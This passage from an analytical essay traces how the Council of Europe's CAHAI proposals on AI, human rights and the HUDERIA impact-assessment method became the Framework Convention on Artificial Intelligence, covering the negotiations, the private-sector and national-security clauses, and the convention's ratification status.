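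In the third step, the city discovers that its contract does not let it inspect the supplier's software and that no official has the authority to suspend the system. In the fourth, it renegotiates the contract, gives a named official that authority, and no longer freezes payments before an investigation is complete. It also tells claimants about the score and how to challenge it. The supplier corrects the model, and the city retests it every three months. If the disparity persists, the city may have to abandon the system.

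These four steps leave out the money saved by catching fraud. Some delegations had wanted to include benefits, but most preferred to concentrate on risks. The usual tests of legality, necessity and proportionality are applied separately, at a later stage, to decide whether the city's aim justifies any remaining interference with claimants' rights. This order makes it harder for the city to use its savings to play down the harm.

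The Committee of Ministers warned about automated decisions on social benefits in a declaration that stressed human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services*. CAHAI had commented on the draft declaration in February 2021.

Effects on democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess than effects on individual rights. CAHAI suggested using rights as a partial guide, since a system that interferes with the right to free elections also harms democracy. It acknowledged that assessors would also need to consider factors such as judicial independence and the misuse of power.

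### From outline to methodology

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute published a far more detailed proposal that David Leslie and his colleagues had prepared for CAHAI. It added a structured way to involve the people affected and an "assurance case", which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a project has met its human rights goals. The committee gained expertise that its small secretariat lacked, but Leslie was also on its bureau, so one of the people steering its work had a professional interest in the method it chose. Member governments made the final decision, which limited this risk.

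CAHAI's successor, the CAI, adopted a HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of risks in context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce harm. It drops CAHAI's separate step on responsibility for managing risks and adds one for involving the people affected, which CAHAI had wanted "where relevant". The methodology is guidance, and states can use other methods.

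### The European Commission's proposal

Like CAHAI's paper, the Commission's proposed AI Act of 21 April 2021 would impose stricter duties on riskier systems, allow supervised testing in regulatory sandboxes and prohibit some uses. But the Commission was writing rules for products sold in the EU's single market. The Council of Europe's Jan Kleijssen called the Commission's approach "very much market orientated" and therefore complementary to CAHAI's.

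The Commission's text was much more precise than CAHAI's. It listed high-risk uses, set out what developers had to do before selling a system, and proposed fines of up to 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover. It also proposed banning social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. CAHAI was concerned about a wider range of practices, including scoring by private companies and the inference of emotions, but it only asked negotiators to make bans possible.

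CAHAI's proposals offered more to people harmed by AI than the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which included no general right to a remedy or to human review. CAHAI wanted both. A treaty could also bind governments outside the EU, including those of the United Kingdom and Turkey. The Act would cover foreign companies that sold AI in the EU, but not how other governments used AI at home.

### Objections to the final paper

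Civil society organisations that had worked with CAHAI said in a joint statement that its recommendations "fall far short of what is needed", according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*. ECNL objected to the treatment of military AI and national security. Its legal adviser Francesca Fanucci told Politico it was "particularly worrisome" that states could decide whether to include dual-use AI, which has civilian and military uses.

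CAHAI had a solid legal reason to exclude defence, because the Council's founding statute places defence outside the organisation's powers. It had less reason to leave the question of national security open, since the secretariat had told delegations that surveillance and the work of security services did not necessarily fall outside the Council's scope. Some delegations wanted to exclude dual-use systems because civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Others replied that this would make the treaty easy to evade. Their argument is stronger, because the exclusion would let a government avoid the rules on a surveillance system by pointing to its military use.

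HUDERIA's non-binding status is also open to criticism. ECNL had called for mandatory human rights impact assessments since CAHAI's early days, and 79% of respondents wanted impact assessments in a binding instrument. CAHAI proposed a non-binding model, arguing that its assessments should fit with national rules and not impose needless costs. It also thought a full assessment should be mandatory when there were clear signs of risk, so these positions are closer than they appear. A treaty could require an assessment and let each state choose the method. But CAHAI did not clearly recommend putting that duty in the treaty, so negotiators could leave it out and still claim to have followed the paper.

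ECNL had also asked for public registers of the AI systems that authorities use. CAHAI accepted this idea and independent audits with public results, but placed both in a possible separate text on the public sector, which might not be binding. It reasoned that a general treaty should not regulate administrative detail. That makes sense for rules about schools or hospitals but is less convincing for a register, because people cannot challenge a fraud score if they do not know that the city uses one.

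## From recommendation to treaty, 2022 to 2026

On 1 January 2022, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced CAHAI, which had examined whether a legal framework was feasible. The CAI's mandate, set out in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), was to "establish an international negotiation process" and deliver an "appropriate legal instrument" by 15 November 2023.

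### The handover

Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official who had sat on CAHAI's bureau, became the CAI's chair. Each member government kept its one vote, and CAHAI's civil society and academic observers, along with the Council's partner technology companies, kept their seats without having to apply again. The secretariat still had one and a half posts, although the yearly budget for plenary meetings rose from CAHAI's 80,000 euros to 135,800 in 2022 and 178,400 in 2023.

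Russia took no part in the CAI, which first met in April 2022, because the Council had expelled it on 16 March, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In CAHAI, Russia had opposed red lines and wanted each state to decide on its own oversight. Its departure did not produce a stricter text on either point, which suggests that other governments also wanted to keep their discretion. But it did reduce what a treaty could achieve. CDT Europe had cited Russian police using facial recognition against protesters as a reason to have a convention, and after March 2022 there was little prospect of Russia joining one.

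### How the treaty became a framework convention

CAHAI had recommended a binding treaty without choosing between a convention and a framework convention, which leaves states more discretion. The CAI's first mandate also left the choice open. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* (2022) shows that the committee discussed a "Zero Draft" in September 2022 with "Framework" in square brackets. Negotiators usually bracket wording they have not settled. The word was still in brackets in February 2023, when the CAI decided to publish a revised draft, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

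At a summit in Reykjavik on 16 and 17 May 2023, the Council's heads of state and government committed to finishing a "Framework Convention". The ministers then used that name in the CAI's next mandate, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), which set a new deadline of 30 April 2024.

The choice was probably due mostly to the range of countries involved. Eleven states from outside the Council joined the negotiations. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Israel and the Holy See had already taken part in CAHAI, while Uruguay, Peru, Costa Rica, Argentina and Australia were new participants. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Parliamentary Assembly who had followed the talks on its behalf, attributed the text's general wording to the need to accommodate these states' different legal and political traditions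 (*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The framework form served CAHAI's aim of letting non-members join, but defeated its aim of giving individuals some direct rights. The January 2023 draft referred to "principles, rules and rights", whereas the final text sets out equality and privacy as principles for governments to implement. Ævarsdóttir pointed out that the form did not require this change, because the Council's framework convention on national minorities refers to individual rights.

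### The negotiations

The CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) counted 68 civil society and industry representatives among the observers.

The European Commission negotiated for the EU, with authorisation that EU governments had given in November 2022. Those governments wanted a treaty compatible with the AI Act, which they were still negotiating among themselves, so the EU had a reason to resist terms stricter than the Act. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for national security, and the treaty has a similar exemption.

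Private companies were the hardest subject, and the December 2023 draft had three options for covering them. Option A applied the treaty equally to public bodies and companies, as CAHAI had proposed. Options B and C set looser duties for companies, such as taking "appropriate steps" or addressing the risks progressively. Ævarsdóttir supported option A but reported that some states would not accept it.

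The United States appears to have been one of them. In January 2024, campaigners told Secretary of State Antony Blinken in a letter that if his department was worried about American law, it should seek an exception for the United States rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. The letter is an opponent's account of the American position, but it would make little sense if Washington had accepted option A.

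Observers had little chance to influence the outcome. A drafting group open only to potential parties met before each plenary, and neither civil society nor the Assembly could attend. Ævarsdóttir recorded no reason for the restriction. Governments often negotiate in private because concessions are easier to make there, but observers could at least have had time to examine the results. According to Ævarsdóttir, the drafting group agreed the final compromise on scope at the end, and the plenary had no meaningful debate on it. Jan Kleijssen, formerly the senior official responsible for CAHAI, also criticised the move away from the open process he had expected.

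The CAI finished its draft in March 2024. In April the Assembly proposed 11 changes, including protection for whistle-blowers, a reference to human review and a narrower exemption for national security. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May without those three changes. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### What survived of CAHAI's proposals

The table compares the Council of Europe's *Possible elements*, CAHAI's final paper, with the treaty.

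| Subject | CAHAI's proposal | Treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private actors | Same scope as public bodies | Art. 3(1)(b): states must address the risks but choose how | Weakened |
| Risk classes | Classes such as low, high and unacceptable | Arts. 1(2) and 16: measures vary with risk, but there are no classes | Weakened |
| Impact assessment | Non-binding method; no clear treaty duty | Art. 16: states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Strengthened |
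| Bans | Power to ban or suspend; two uses singled out | Art. 16(4): states assess the need for a ban; no examples | Weakened |
| Human review | A right in the public sector, with exceptions | Art. 15(1): procedural safeguards; no mention of human review | Weakened |
| Notice of AI use | Right to know about AI in decisions and conversations | Arts. 14(2) and 15(2): information where appropriate; states "seek to ensure" notice | Weakened |
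| Whistle-blowers | Protection, within legal limits on disclosure | No article | Dropped |
| Civil liability | Study whether a common approach is needed | No common rules; Art. 9 requires accountability in general terms | Not taken up |
| Oversight bodies | Consider independent, properly funded authorities | Art. 26: one or more effective, independent mechanisms | Mostly kept |
| Committee of the parties | A committee to support implementation | Arts. 23 and 24: a Conference of the Parties, with regular reports from states | Strengthened |
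| National security | Left for negotiators to decide | Art. 3(2): states need not apply the treaty | Exempted |

CAHAI's proposals for institutions and procedures fared better in the treaty than its proposals for rights that individuals could claim. The duty to assess risks is a gain, although states do not have to use HUDERIA to meet it.

The negotiators weakened the proposal for human review but did not drop it. The drafts of January and December 2023 mentioned human review in the treaty itself. In the final draft, the negotiators moved it to the explanatory report, as an example of a suitable safeguard. That report can help a court understand the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a benefits claimant could not rely on it as she could on an article of the treaty.

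The treaty weakens CAHAI's position on bans less than it appears to, because CAHAI had also left the decision to each state. The treaty omits the two uses that CAHAI singled out, biometric surveillance and social scoring, but it also omits CAHAI's demanding condition that no other measure be "equally efficient". Governments therefore have more freedom under the treaty than under CAHAI's paper, both to ban a system and to allow it.

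CAHAI had also suggested considering bans on research into systems that pose an unacceptable risk. The treaty instead exempts research and development under Article 3(3), unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could train a dangerous model largely outside the treaty, although the treaty would cover a test that might harm people beyond the laboratory. Once the company releases the model, its design and development should "in principle" comply, but by then it may be too late to prevent the danger.

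### How the private-sector clause works

The whole treaty applies to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf (Article 3(1)(a)). A state must also "address risks and impacts" from other private AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose (Article 3(1)(b)).

When it signs or ratifies the treaty, each state must declare how it will address AI risks from companies. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main principles and duties, to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". The drafters accepted that these need not involve new legislation and could be administrative or voluntary. A state can change its declaration at any time.

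Suppose the supplier of a city's fraud score also sells the software to private landlords, who use it to reject tenants. The first rule covers the city's use and the supplier's work for the city, and the second covers the landlords' use. If the country has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI, and the software significantly affects a rejected tenant's rights, she should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and complain to an authority. If the country has chosen other measures, the government might offer her only a voluntary code for landlords.

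The declarations made so far vary in the same way. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three. Norway chose to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not name any. The EU declared that it will apply the chapters through the AI Act and that other EU laws may contribute.

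The drafters wanted the declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency. Ukraine's declaration provides neither, because it repeats the wording of the option and companies and citizens can't tell from it what to expect. The EU's is more informative, but it relies on existing law, so the treaty may change little for companies there.

Ævarsdóttir would have accepted a treaty that covered companies by default and let a state opt out under strict conditions. A government would then have had to justify an exception publicly. The final clause instead gives full coverage and "other appropriate measures" equal standing, a result she called "à la carte".

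The compromise has some merit. Any state can still apply the full treaty to companies, and a state that chooses the weaker option still has a binding duty to act. States must also report on their measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The drafters expected the more reluctant states to move toward full coverage over time, but this depends on peer pressure because the Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations. Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CAHAI was also a Council of Europe body and it proposed covering both equally.

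### Objections and the drafters' defence

Kleijssen wrote that the draft "falls short of the high expectations" that CAHAI's final report had raised. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, thought the provisions so general that countries would apply them differently. It also objected that the draft lacked criteria for bans and examples of prohibited uses. The European network of national human rights institutions criticised phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", which make it hard to show that a government has not met its commitments.

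The drafters said they had deliberately kept the treaty general. They wanted principles that governments could apply flexibly as the technology changed, and they did not intend to create new human rights. Existing human rights treaties would still bind the states that had joined them. This reasonably answers the fear that the treaty lowers existing protection, but it does little to address the argument in CAHAI's feasibility study that existing rights were too general to deal with AI on their own.

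National security caused a sharper dispute. CAHAI had left the question open, and the treaty lets a state exempt AI activities that protect its national security interests. The drafters stressed that those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary policing where national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when a state uses them for other purposes. The exemption is therefore narrower than some CAHAI delegations had wanted, since they had sought to exclude all dual-use systems.

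Ævarsdóttir still considered the exemption for national security unjustified. The European Convention on Human Rights already allows states to restrict many rights for national security if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Convention 108+ also covers national security, with exceptions. She wanted the AI treaty to work the same way. She also warned that the line between policing and national security can blur, as it had in recent spyware cases.

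Her argument is the stronger one. If an intelligence agency uses AI to choose whom to watch, the older human rights treaties still apply, but the new treaty's duties to assess risks, keep records and provide oversight do not. States must report on private companies, but not on their use of the exemption. The separate exclusion of national defence departs less from CAHAI's position, since CAHAI also considered defence outside the Council's powers.

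CAHAI had asked negotiators to consider sustainability, and the drafts of January and December 2023 included a provision on health and the environment. Negotiators dropped the provision late in the process, and the final treaty mentions these subjects only in passing, in the preamble and in an article on public consultation. The Assembly tried to restore a general duty but failed.

### Signatures and ratifications

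The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, as of 23 October 2026. Because of the three-month wait, the treaty cannot take effect before 2027.

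The EU signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

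No EU country has signed separately, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's 19 members outside the EU. Of these, 15 have signed, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

The United Kingdom and the United States also signed on the opening day. Neither has ratified or made a declaration on private companies. Five of the 11 outside states that took part in the negotiations have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The negotiators gave up equal coverage of companies partly to keep such countries involved, but none of the five has ratified so far.

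### CAHAI's influence on other AI rules

CAHAI's influence on the treaty is well documented. The ministers took note of its final paper before instructing the CAI, and the table above shows how many of the paper's subjects the negotiators took up. There is much less evidence that CAHAI shaped the rules of other organisations.

The documented borrowing was mostly by the treaty from other instruments. The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the one the OECD adopted in November 2023. The drafters also took account of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G7's principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the EU's AI Act. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the treaty, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, declared that the AI Act "goes global".

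UNESCO's recommendation, adopted in November 2021, contains similar ideas. It rejects using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, the two dangers that CAHAI singled out about a week later. But UNESCO had a seat in CAHAI and the two bodies were drafting at the same time, so the similarity does not show who influenced whom.

The AI Act shares CAHAI's risk-based approach and bans some forms of social scoring. The Commission may not have taken the risk-based approach from CAHAI, because it had already proposed stricter rules for high-risk AI in its White Paper of February 2020, ten months before CAHAI adopted its feasibility study. The Commission published its proposal for the Act four months after the study.
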